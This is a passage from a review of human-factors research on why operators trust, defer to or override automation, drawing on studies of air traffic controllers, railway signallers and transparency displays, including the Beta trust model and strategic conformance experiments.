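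People can infer one basis for trust from another. For example, someone who knows how a tool works can estimate how well it will perform in heavy traffic. Trust with several bases tends to be more robust than trust with only one. If a controller trusts a tool only because of its record, a single bad advisory removes much of the reason for trusting it. A controller who also knows the tool's purpose and methods may recognise the bad advisory as an exception.

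This helps to explain why Muir and Moray found, in the milk plant, that faith was the best predictor of overall trust in a new machine at first and predictability was the best predictor last. Muir had expected the opposite order. Lee and See point out that operators had read a description of the machine's purpose before they had seen it do much, so they initially had little else to base their trust on. They conclude that trust depends on the available information and doesn't develop in fixed stages. In Jieun Lee's replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout, which is also evidence against a fixed sequence.

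### Misuse, disuse and calibration

If trust guides behaviour, then badly calibrated trust should lead to misuse and disuse. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse as neglect or underuse. (They also describe abuse, which is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this will affect the performance of the people who remain.)

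Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers have not considered how rare the hazard is. As an invented example, suppose a hazard occurs on 10 out of 10,000 occasions, and an alarm detects all 10 but also sounds on 5% of the safe occasions. That produces about 500 false alarms, so only one alarm in about 50 is real. People who stop responding are ignoring a detector that catches every hazard, but they are right that nearly all its alarms are false. Telling them to trust it more would not solve the problem, but reducing the false alarms might.

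Misuse is also hard to identify, because a missed fault is not enough to show that someone trusted the system too much. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks often missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots with several tasks missed failures too. One interpretation is that people become complacent. But Kelly and colleagues report Moray's objection that it is rational to check a reliable system less often, and that even someone who checks at the best possible intervals will miss some faults. Researchers would need to compare how often people checked with how often they should have.

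Calibration also involves how trust varies, not just its average level. Lee and See use "resolution" for how much trust differs between levels of capability. A controller who trusts a tool that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. They use "specificity" for whether trust is tied to a particular function and moment. For example, a controller might trust a tool to detect traffic conflicts but not to choose the turn, or trust it less during a storm.

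### How trust changes with experience

Good experiences with a system raise trust and bad ones lower it, but according to Lee and See, the worst things a system does influence trust the most. Whether people can predict a fault can also matter more than its size. In process-control experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, presumably because operators can learn to compensate for a constant one.

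Guo and Yang's Beta model describes this process mathematically. It is Bayesian, meaning that it treats trust as a belief that people update as evidence arrives. The belief concerns how likely the machine is to succeed, and it takes the form of a beta distribution, a curve over all the probabilities from 0 to 1. Two numbers determine its shape: a, which represents good experiences, and b, which represents bad ones. Trust is the average of the distribution:

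Trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. If both weights are 1, this is the standard Bayesian method of estimating a success rate. A larger weight for failures makes trust easier to lose than to gain.

The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 4.

| | a | b | Trust |
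|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After ten successes | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |
| After one failure | 18 | 6 | 0.75 |

One failure more than cancels the effect of ten successes. Trust would take another 36 successes to return to 0.90, because a would have to reach 54. Earlier successes do make the drop smaller, though. If the same failure had happened at the start, trust would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.57.

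The unequal weights also affect calibration in the long run. Suppose the machine succeeds 90% of the time. On average, each use adds 0.9 to a and 0.4 to b, so trust approaches 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69, however long the person uses it. Someone who weights failures this heavily will always trust the machine less than its success rate justifies. That may still be sensible if a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, but then the trust value reflects both reliability and the relative harm of failures.

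Under this model and Lee and Moray's rule, two similar people can end up behaving very differently. Suppose two plant operators both have trust of 0.75 after the failure, but one has self-confidence of 0.70 and the other 0.80. The first leaves the pump on automatic, sees it work, and regains trust. The second switches to manual and sees no more successes, so trust stays at 0.75. Lee and See describe the same feedback loop and add that it depends on the type of automation, because people can watch a system that only provides information without relying on it, but they can't see how well an automatic pump works unless they let it run.

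In this simple form, the model gives the same result whatever order the successes and failures come in. But Lee and See report that early unreliability has a lasting effect, and that trust is more resilient when a system starts well and gets worse than when it starts badly and improves. The feedback loop could explain part of this, since people who give up on a system early don't see it improve. A failure's effect is also permanent in the model, whereas in John Lee's time-series work the effect of a fault is greatest immediately and then fades. Kelly and colleagues interpret that work as showing that only the last one or two experiences during a session matter.

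### Patton's test of the rule

In three experiments, Patton tested whether the difference between trust and self-confidence predicts when people choose to use automation, and whether task difficulty also matters. In earlier research, people tended to depend more on automation as tasks became harder if it was always present, but a few studies in which people could switch it on or off found no such effect.

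In the first experiment, people did two tasks at once in a simulated warehouse, with an easier and a harder version. They used the automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low, as the rule predicts. The harder version did not make them use it more, but it did not lower their self-confidence either, so the rule did not predict an increase.

In the second experiment, people had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels, which suggests that difficulty matters if the contrast is large enough. The difference between trust and self-confidence was again related to use. But people rated their trust and self-confidence only at the end, so the experiment could not show whether the ratings had changed with difficulty. Use may also have partly influenced the ratings, because people who had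 relied on the automation had seen more of what it could do.

The third experiment used the same task to compare its actual difficulty with how hard people felt it was. Both perceived workload and changes in the difference between people's trust in the automation and their self-confidence influenced how much they used the automation.

These results support using the rule to predict whether people defer or override, but it doesn't fully explain their choice. Self-confidence clearly matters too, especially since Patton's review of earlier studies found only a weak correlation between trust alone and dependence. The rule also leaves out workload, which matters as well. The ratings don't establish that trust causes use. A stronger test would change people's self-confidence directly, for example by giving some of them misleadingly good scores for their manual work, and then measure whether they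 override more.

### What the view predicts

The view predicts that controllers will override a tool most often soon after it has visibly failed, and that those surest of their own solutions will be the most likely to do so. A failure nobody can explain should lead to more overriding than a larger error that people know how to correct for. Distrust of one part of a tool should also spread to its other parts. If the altitude display is wrong, controllers may start rejecting good turns the tool suggests, while continuing to use a separate tool as before. When people trust a system more than it deserves, the view predicts that they will override it too little and let bad advice stand.

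On this view, people should accept higher levels of automation once they trust the system enough to give up doing the work themselves. Some evidence from air traffic control is encouraging. Kelly and colleagues describe a Dutch survey in which more than 60% of controllers disagreed with the statement that they did not trust new technology designed to make their job easier. Managers had expected more distrust. Controllers had also come to rely on short-term conflict alert, a warning system with known reliability problems. Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers will trust imperfect automation if they understand its limits and can see its benefits.

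But a conflict alert leaves the solution to the controller, and trust in a tool that warns may not carry over to one that acts. Muir and Moray showed that distrust spreads between functions of the same component, but trust may not spread as easily. Higher levels of automation are also harder to learn about safely, because people may have to put the system in charge before they can see how well it performs. On this view, it makes sense to introduce them gradually, where a failure would do little harm.

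The rule also implies that skilled drivers should need more trust than poor drivers before they let a car drive itself. People who cannot drive have little confidence in their own driving, so they may instead compare their trust in the car with their trust in a taxi driver. The rule further implies that people who trust a system more than themselves should be willing to let it make the final decision. If they still refuse, something other than a lack of trust must be the reason.

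## The view that understanding the system comes first

In the trust view, knowing how a machine works is one of several possible reasons to trust it. A rival view holds that this knowledge comes first, because people can trust or overrule a system sensibly only if they can predict what it will do and where it will fail. Without that understanding, they may trust it exactly as much as its average record deserves and still override advice they should have followed.

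In a hypothetical example, a tool without weather data gives a controller 600 resolution advisories, 500 in clear weather and 100 near storms. It is right 495 times (99%) in clear weather but only 45 times (45%) near storms, or 90% of the time overall. The controller's own solutions are right 85% of the time in any weather.

| What the controller does | Right decisions out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Always overrides | 510 |
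| Always defers | 540 |
| Defers in clear weather, overrides near storms | 580 |

If the controller knew only that the tool was right 90% of the time, her best policy would be to always defer to it. To do better, she needs to know about the missing weather data, but not how the tool calculates a turn.

Lee and See's account is consistent with this controller's case, because her trust depends on the situation. The two views differ mainly over what to improve. Supporters of the trust view would first try to improve the tool's record, while supporters of the understanding view would help her predict its failures.

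### Railway signallers and a system in long use

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, argue that laboratory experiments may miss the importance of understanding. Participants are usually novices who spend little time with the system and can only switch it on or off. In safety-critical workplaces, the automation is already very reliable and the operators are well trained, so something other than reliability may explain why some operators intervene and others don't.

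They studied railway signallers in four British control centres who worked with Automated Route Setting (ARS), software that had run parts of the UK network for several decades. ARS sets each train's route from the timetable and prioritises trains when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next. Signallers can switch it off, but they usually leave it on and intervene briefly, either by setting a route before ARS does or by disabling it on one section of track.

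Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes. Every five seconds, an observer recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling ("quiet time"). Each of eight workstations had three sessions, always between 4:30 and 6 p.m., so signallers at the same workstation dealt with nearly the same trains. They still behaved very differently. Intervening took up 9% of the time on average but ranged from 1% to 19%, and quiet time ranged from 4% to 66%.

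The signallers also rated their agreement with 19 statements. One was "I trust ARS", and the other 18 covered nine dimensions that earlier researchers had linked to trust: reliability, robustness in varied circumstances, understandability, competence, feedback about intended actions, dependability, personal attachment, predictability and faith.

The researchers then compared eight signallers who intervened little, relative to others at the same workstation, with five who intervened a lot. The groups differed on seven statements. In the table, t is the difference between the two group averages divided by its standard error, so a larger value means a clearer difference.

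| Statement, in short | Who agreed more | t |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how ARS works | Low interveners | 2.85 |
| I understand why it makes its decisions | Low interveners | 2.78 |
| I trust ARS | Low interveners | 2.48 |
| I can rely on it to function properly | Low interveners | 2.43 |
| It gives explicit information on what it will do | Low interveners | 2.39 |
| I feel certain it will cope, even without a reason to expect it | Low interveners | 2.37 |
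| It is very unpredictable | High interveners | 2.34 |

Ratings differed between the groups on two of the three statements about understanding, but on only one of the six about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues therefore rank understanding above reliability. Signallers with more quiet time also found ARS easier to understand, while the amount of monitoring was unrelated to any of the ratings.

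With 13 people, the difference between a t of 2.85 and one of 2.43 is too small to support that ranking. The researchers tested 19 statements against three activities, and 57 tests would produce about three significant results by chance. They found nine, but none would survive a standard correction for so many tests. One signaller also intervened far more in one session than in another, at the same workstation and with trains running smoothly both times, so a single session may not show whether someone intervenes often.

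Everyone also used the same system, a problem that a larger sample would not remove. In the milk plant experiments, the researchers varied the pump's reliability. ARS was equally reliable for all the signallers, and they all agreed that it performed well in normal conditions. Since neither its reliability nor their view of it varied much, neither can explain why the signallers differed, however much it matters. If ARS became unreliable, all of them might start to override it.

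The signallers in this study also estimated their own understanding. The simulator pilots who could explain their autopilot but did not recognise what it was doing would presumably have rated themselves highly too. Intervening less may have led to better understanding, rather than the reverse, because signallers who rarely intervene see more of what ARS does when left alone. Balfe and colleagues also did not judge whether the interventions were sensible, so the study shows only who overrode ARS more often.

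### Controllers who know where their tools go wrong

Fieldwork in UK air traffic control shows in more detail what operators know about their tools. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors.

The controllers' tools warn them of possible traffic conflicts, and many of the warnings are false. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were not real, and that the skill lay in filtering them out. Another called 90% of a tool's output "spot on" but had been caught out before and knew when to be careful. Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as a map of "trust contours" that shows where a tool deserves more or less trust. Controllers build this knowledge partly from each other's experience.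 They work in watches, groups that share the same shifts, and swap tips about what each tool is good for.

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, list the resources that controllers use to judge a tool:

- what they and their colleagues have learned about the unusual cases in which its output needs checking
- their understanding of how it works
- checks on the spot, such as comparing its output with that of other tools
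- their training, which instructs them never to rely on tools alone.

Knowing how the tool works is only one part of understanding the system. A controller could learn from a colleague that a tool gives many false warnings about climbing aircraft, and use that knowledge well, without finding out why.

The fieldwork is better evidence of how controllers work with imperfect tools than of how well they do so. Procter and Rouncefield did not count how often controllers dismissed a real warning or acted on a false one, and people may overstate their own skill when they describe it.

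Procter and Rouncefield infer that AI agents could be useful in air traffic control without being perfect, as long as controllers can recognise where the agents fail. In the later paper, an agent might control the traffic while a controller supervises it, or a controller might do the work and accept or reject the agent's recommendations. In both cases, controllers would need training in the agent's methods and limits, and would need to see enough of its behaviour to judge whether an action is appropriate. Supervising would also give them less practice. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, the qualification to work a particular sector, so Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continuing some hands-on work.

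An AI agent that chooses manoeuvres does far more than the tools they studied. A false warning distracts a controller for a moment, but a poor manoeuvre that looks reasonable may be much harder to spot. Nobody has years of experience with such agents, either. According to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, no system in operation automates controllers' decision-making.

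### From a displayed reason to a decision

A new system has no experienced users who can warn others about its faults, so designers try to show some of that knowledge on the screen. In a US Army Research Laboratory report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) divide the information into three levels. The air traffic examples are invented.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
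|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goals and proposed action | Turn the first aircraft right to pass behind the second |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it has considered | A left turn would bring it close to a third aircraft |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, and how uncertain that is | The aircraft will pass 7 miles apart, give or take 1 mile |

The display should help the operator predict what the system will do and how well it will work. That prediction should lead to calibrated trust, which should lead to a good decision about whether to defer. Suppose the second level shows that the tool used an old wind report. The controller knows the wind has changed, so she expects the aircraft to pass closer together than the tool predicts. She trusts this advisory less and overrides it.

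Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust in general, because a transparent display should make people trust an unreliable system less. The display succeeds if people accept correct advice more often and reject wrong advice more often. Even then, someone who rejects wrong advice may replace it with a bad solution of their own.

There is some experimental evidence that a display can help people predict what a system will do. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which people monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers. They predicted the robot's future state better when the display showed all three levels than when it showed only the first two. This is unsurprising, because the third level included the robot's own projections. But people also understood the robot's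 reasoning better, even though the third level did not directly show it. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement.

### Routes that people could not see

*Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, applied the harder test of whether people then act differently. They recruited 120 students in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. The students steered five simulated drones away from each other and from hazards while also identifying targets. Some had no help, while others had a display that highlighted predicted conflicts, a planner that offered a new route, or both. Students with only the planner could accept a route by clicking a button, but they could not see the route or the conflict that had prompted it. The warnings were correct 90% of the time, and the planner's routes always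 avoided the danger.

Turkish students with the planner alone accepted 22% of the routes it offered, the lowest share of any group, and Taiwanese students who also had highlighting accepted 79%, the highest. American and Turkish students accepted an average of 5.5 routes without highlighting and 13.2 with it. Taiwanese students accepted 11.3 without it and 14.7 with it, so they were much more willing to use the planner without seeing the reasons for its routes. Chien and colleagues attribute this to culture, but the groups also differed in field of study and computer use. The Americans studied information science, while the others studied business. The Turkish students used computers for 18 hours a week, compared with 31 for the Taiwanese.

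In the experiment, students who trusted the system more accepted more routes when there was no highlighting, with a correlation of 0.30, but the correlation fell to 0.09 with highlighting. Chien and colleagues conclude that people fall back on trust when they cannot see for themselves. They compare the planner to a household thermostat. The owner can predict what it will do if it shows the temperature, the setting and whether the heating is on, but has to trust it if it shows nothing.

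That is plausible, but the two correlations are weak evidence for it. They appear to count each of the 90 students in a condition twice, once per session. With 90 independent observations, chance could easily produce correlations as far apart as 0.30 and 0.09. The study also does not separate routes that avoided a real conflict from those prompted by a false warning. More acceptance was mostly good here, because most warnings were correct, but highlighting may not have helped anyone reject the false ones.

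### Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, measured the two separately. In 200 simulated missions, 131 Australian students chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicles. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time.

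For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the software gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed how the software calculated each score and which conditions, such as rain, it took into account. The software's mistakes came from missing or miscalculating one of these conditions, so a careful student could find them on the detailed display. About half the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation.

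| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice (no confidence information) | 85% | 91% |
| Accepted correct advice (with confidence information) | 87% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice (both groups) | 72% | 73% |

The students accepted more correct advice with the detailed display but were hardly any better at rejecting wrong advice. Signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer, helps to interpret this. Let H be the rate of accepting correct advice and F the rate of accepting wrong advice:

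Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a negative c means that students leaned towards agreeing. With the detailed display, average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and bias (c) moved from −0.25 to −0.39. Students became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but also readier to agree. The greater readiness to agree would by itself have made them accept more wrong advice, but the improvement in telling the two apart offset this, so they accepted about as much wrong advice as before.

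By the standard of Chen and colleagues, the detailed display achieved half of its purpose. Students who used it made about four more right choices per 100 missions, nearly all of them by accepting correct advice. But they still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even though the display showed them the evidence. Their ratings of trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 out of 5, although the software was no more reliable than before.

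Confidence information did not help overall. When the software was highly confident, students accepted more correct advice but rejected only 64% of wrong advice, compared with 74% when it was somewhat confident. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback telling people whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display did not help them use the advice more accurately either.

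The recommendation itself may discourage people from checking the system's information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people made faster and more accurate decisions with recommendations but became worse at telling whether that information was accurate.

The wider evidence on transparency is mixed. The reviews that Tatasciore and colleagues cite link it to more accurate use of automation, but Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that it improves task performance on average. In one experiment with air traffic controllers, greater transparency did not raise acceptance.

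### Systems that nobody fully understands

The software in these experiments did calculations short enough to fit on a screen. A modern learned system, such as a neural network, may depend on millions of numbers set during training, and even its developers cannot fully explain how those numbers produce a given output. If people had to understand a system's inner workings to overrule it sensibly, nobody could do so with a learned system of this kind.

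Supporters of the view can reply that operators need to know a system's limits more than its inner workings. The controller near the storm needed one fact about missing data, and the UK controllers knew which warnings to doubt. A driver can learn that a car's automatic steering fails on faded lane markings without knowing how the car recognises them.

The reply works only if people can recognise the limits in advance. Anyone can see a storm, but a learned system may fail in situations that look ordinary to its operator, and a software update may change where it fails. Rule-based agents have an advantage in this respect. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), they are easy to interpret and work much as controllers do, but they generally assume that a standard manoeuvre will be safe in a familiar arrangement of aircraft. A controller who knows this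 can watch for unfamiliar arrangements.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to comment aloud as they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules its developers wrote with experts' help, while Falcon searches for the most efficient safe routes for several aircraft together. The display circled the aircraft that had influenced each decision and, for Falcon, showed the planned routes.

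The circles helped controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers judged Hawk too cautious, since the difference was only 12 knots and the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. They found Falcon harder to follow because it showed so much at once. Falcon was complex enough to cause this difficulty even though neither agent is a learned system. These findings are preliminary and consist of controllers' comments, without a measure of how well the controllers predicted either agent.

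The reason a system displays for a decision also has to be the actual reason for it. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), about a simulated copy of UK airspace, calls for separate checks on each kind of agent, because what makes an aircraft relevant depends on how the agent works. Experts can then compare the aircraft circled as relevant with those they would have chosen. That comparison shows whether the explanation is sensible, but a learned system could give a sensible explanation that had little to do with its decision.

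The controllers did not always trust transparent agents. They became more negative about an agent when it repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, as one would expect if transparency reveals faults. But Procter and colleagues also found that controllers could still lack trust in an agent that was transparent and safe, because it did not control traffic the way they thought a good controller should.

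## The view that people accept machines that solve problems as they do

The third explanation, strategic conformance, is that people resist a machine because it solves a problem differently from how they would. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) tested this idea in air traffic control.

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) defines the match between person and machine in terms of the individual's problem-solving style, which covers both the solution and the reasoning behind it. A controller has to infer the software's reasoning from its solution, as she would with a colleague. If the software proposes the turn she already had in mind, she will probably assume that its reasoning also matches hers.

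Earlier designers mostly tried to make software resemble controllers in general. EUROCONTROL's Controller Resolution Assistant, for example, was meant to offer a ranked list of solutions based on the answers of a group of controllers. Westin argues that such a list suits only some of its users if controllers differ from one another.

He expects conformance to matter most when a system is new, because familiar solutions give people a reason to use the system before they trust it. The idea draws on research into how innovations spread, in which compatibility with people's values, experience and needs is among the strongest influences on early adoption.

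### Two safe ways to separate two aircraft

Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same altitude and speed, one east and the other north. Each is 20 nautical miles from the point where their routes cross, so they will collide unless the controller acts. She could turn the eastbound aircraft 22 degrees to the right, so that it passes behind the other. Or she could turn both aircraft 11 degrees to the right. In this layout, the distance at which they pass depends only on the sum of the two turns:

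Passing distance = √2 × 20 × sin(total turn ÷ 2)

The total is 22 degrees either way, so the aircraft pass about 5.4 miles apart, just over the required 5.

The single large turn adds about 1.6 miles to the eastbound aircraft's path by the time it has made 20 miles of progress along its original route. The two small turns add less than 0.4 miles to each aircraft's path over the same stretch, so software that minimises distance would turn both. A controller might still prefer to turn one, because that takes a single instruction and leaves her less to monitor. According to Westin, controllers often name this "set-and-forget" solution as their favourite, while others like to share the detour fairly between the two aircraft.

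Neither preference is a mistake, so a controller can reject a correct advisory without misunderstanding it. She may also reject it because checking an unfamiliar solution takes time and she already has one of her own that she knows will work.

Timing can also be part of the mismatch. Westin describes the User Request Evaluation Tool, a conflict-detection aid whose advice often arrived after controllers had already found the traffic conflict. They used it mainly to replace paper flight strips and amend routes, which was not what its designers intended.

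### Controllers' own solutions in disguise

A direct test of the idea would need software that solves problems exactly as a particular person does, and nobody had built any. Researchers in MUFASA, a European project, imitated such software with recordings. They asked 16 controllers in Shannon, Ireland, to solve traffic conflicts by hand. About three weeks later, they showed the same controllers recorded solutions that were presented as an automated system's advice.

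Each scenario lasted two minutes and contained one planned traffic conflict. The researchers disguised repeated scenarios by rotating the map and renaming the points on it. All aircraft stayed at one altitude, so controllers could change only headings and speeds. A ring around the selected aircraft showed which headings were safe.

Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own solution to the same traffic conflict. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which also worked but used a different aircraft or manoeuvre. The researchers told the controllers that every advisory was safe, though not necessarily the best. No controller reported recognising their own solutions.

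| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the controller's average | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. The two kinds of advice differed in which controller's solution they showed. Both came from human controllers and looked the same on the screen, so a general liking for human-like solutions cannot explain these results.

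Traffic affected acceptance about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. The gap between their agreement with their own solutions and with their colleagues' was also smaller in heavy traffic (0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in light traffic), but this difference was not statistically significant. Controllers may have evaluated advice less fully under time pressure. Westin later interpreted the results as showing that they evaluated it adequately but had time to try alternatives in light traffic.

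The researchers also varied whether the software carried out an advisory or let it lapse if the controller did nothing for 15 seconds. This made no detectable difference, but controllers usually responded within about six seconds, so the setting rarely affected what happened.

The comparison between controllers' own solutions and their colleagues' has a weakness, because the researchers drew the contrasting solutions from any colleague, and these may have been worse on average. If they had paired the controllers and swapped their solutions, each solution would have appeared once as somebody's own and once as a colleague's, and differences in quality would have cancelled out. Westin acknowledges that the traffic layout favoured some solutions, and in one scenario nearly three quarters of the solutions moved the same aircraft. A contrasting solution for a typical controller could therefore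 be one that most colleagues had avoided too.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

People rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8%, according to TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*. If they simply accepted solutions that matched their own, they should have accepted nearly all of them. Westin's dissertation gives 64 rejections, or 25%, which agrees with its total of 337 accepted advisories out of 512.

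Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, examined three possible reasons with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. The controllers might solve the same problem differently from one day to the next, they might dislike advice from a machine, or the display might not have shown them why the advice made sense.

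Inconsistency alone could account for the rejections. Suppose controllers always accept an advisory that matches what they want at that moment, and accept other advisories as often as they accepted their colleagues' solutions. Let m be the share of replays that still match what they want:

Acceptance of replays = m + (1 − m) × 0.566

For acceptance to be 75%, m has to be about 0.42, which means controllers would have wanted the same solution again only about 42% of the time.

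Their manual solutions suggest that this is possible. The 16 MUFASA controllers had solved each traffic conflict four times, and Westin counted them as consistent if they did the same thing at least three times. In one scenario, only one of the 16 was consistent down to the direction of the manoeuvre. Controllers were more consistent in broader choices, such as which aircraft should pass first. They had also seen how their first solutions turned out, so some may have learned from a poor one and rejected it when they saw it again.

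In the follow-up, all 14 controllers were consistent under at least one of four definitions, but chance could explain some of this. One definition was based on whether the controller moved an aircraft in front of the other or behind it. If controllers had decided by coin toss, each would have had a 62.5% chance (10 of the 16 possible sequences) of making the same choice at least three times out of four. About nine of the 14 would then have looked consistent, and the actual number was 11. Ten controllers did the same thing all four times under at least one definition, which is harder to explain by luck, although four definitions gave them several chances.

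### Advice with a machine's name on it

A dislike of machines could explain why controllers rejected some of their own solutions and some of their colleagues', but not why they preferred their own, since they thought software had produced both. To test for such a dislike, the researchers gave each of the five experienced controllers in the follow-up study four advisories, two labelled as coming from an air traffic controller and two as coming from automation. Under each label, one advisory followed the controller's own style and the other a colleague's.

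The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. The one rejected was in the controller's own style and labeled as coming from automation, but a single rejection is almost no evidence about bias. Two of the five controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance was also a poor measure of their opinion.

On a scale between the two sources, their average questionnaire answers slightly favoured the human adviser, by 19% for similarity to the controller's own solutions and by 6.6% for safety. The advice was identical under both labels, so these answers reflect the label or chance. Two of the five gave neutral answers throughout, so the preference came entirely from the other three.

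Other research does not suggest that people simply dislike machines. Westin's review finds that people expect more of an automated adviser than of a human one at first, but lose more trust in it after a mistake. In a driving experiment by Ma and Kaber, students expected fewer errors from automated directions than from a human guide. After both made errors, the students trusted both less and slightly preferred the human. However, the human guide spoke by telephone while the automated directions appeared as text, so the students may have preferred hearing a voice. In MUFASA every advisory was safe, so the controllers had no such errors to react to.

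### Nine trainees and two displays

The study with the nine trainees tested the third explanation, the interface. One display showed which headings were unsafe at the aircraft's current speed. A more detailed one showed unsafe combinations of heading and speed as triangles, which the trainees could also use to work out where the other aircraft were.

Participants found the richer display more cluttered but better at helping them understand why the system had suggested a solution. But they accepted 72.2% of advisories with either display. Difficulty understanding the system's reasons therefore does not seem to have caused many rejections, although neither display showed why the software preferred one safe solution to another.

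The trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 in a colleague's (66.7%). *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports that conformance had no significant effect. The difference was only two advisories, so the experiment could not have detected even an effect as large as MUFASA's, and it neither confirms nor contradicts that earlier result.

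The effect may also be smaller in trainees, who may not have settled habits for an advisory to match. The richer display may have changed their preferences too. The researchers had worked out each trainee's style from solutions the trainee made with the simpler display. With the richer one, trainees tended to use more speed changes, and they agreed slightly more with their colleagues' solutions than with their own. Software that has learned someone's preferences may therefore need to learn them again when the display changes.

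### Personal, group and optimised advice

The MAHALO project tested conformance with machine learning in 2022. These were the simulations in which controllers could nudge an advisory by a few degrees as well as replace it. Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers and analysed the results of 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The controllers first solved 36 traffic conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that gave them three kinds of advice:

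- **Personal advice** followed the controller's own habits.
- **Group advice** followed the habits of the controllers taking part.
- **Optimised advice** ignored their habits and aimed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation as possible.

Each kind appeared with three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only a line for the proposed heading. The middle added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds. The highest also explained the solution in words, including how far apart the aircraft should pass. There were two scenarios, so each controller completed 18 runs.

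The group advice came from a neural network trained on pictures of the controllers' displays, each labelled with the controller's action, such as turning a certain aircraft 11 to 15 degrees to the right. The optimised advice came from an existing algorithm that a learning program had adjusted. In this algorithm, aircraft repel each other like electric charges and the destination attracts them.

The researchers had hoped to train a separate network on each controller. This looked feasible after an earlier experiment with 12 novices, in which networks trained on one person predicted that person's solutions better than networks trained on the whole group, and worked best for the most consistent people. But MAHALO had too little data from each controller for the personal networks to work reliably, so the researchers instead based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's six solutions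 to a scenario. The experiment therefore tested a machine that had learned from a group, but not one that had learned from an individual.

The results differed between the two countries:

| | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Passing distance of the optimised advice | 6.6 and 7.7 miles | 10.7 and 10.5 miles |
| When it appeared | 20 seconds into the run | 96 to 114 seconds into the run |
| First scenario | Controllers usually accepted optimised advice unchanged and nudged the other two kinds | Controllers usually accepted personal advice unchanged and often nudged optimised advice |
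| Second scenario | No significant difference in acceptance | Controllers usually accepted personal and group advice unchanged, and often nudged or adjusted optimised advice |

These differences may have nothing to do with nationality. The researchers had given the learning program different options in each simulation, so the "optimised" advice differed. In Italy it came early, with a small turn and a tight passing distance, while in Sweden it came later than most controllers would have acted and kept the aircraft much further apart.

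Controllers in the Italian study agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice designed to match their own habits, but they also rated the optimised advice as more similar to what they would have done. The personalised advice may have failed to match their habits, in which case the result is not evidence against strategic conformance. Most controllers had varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much, so six solutions were too few to describe anyone's style well.

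In both countries, controllers agreed most with the advice they rated as most like their own solutions. This fits the theory, which concerns perceived similarity, but it is not strong support. Controllers gave both ratings at the same moment, and they may have rated a solution as similar to their own because they liked it. The MUFASA replays avoid this problem because the researchers decided in advance which solutions matched.

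### When an explanation reveals a disagreement

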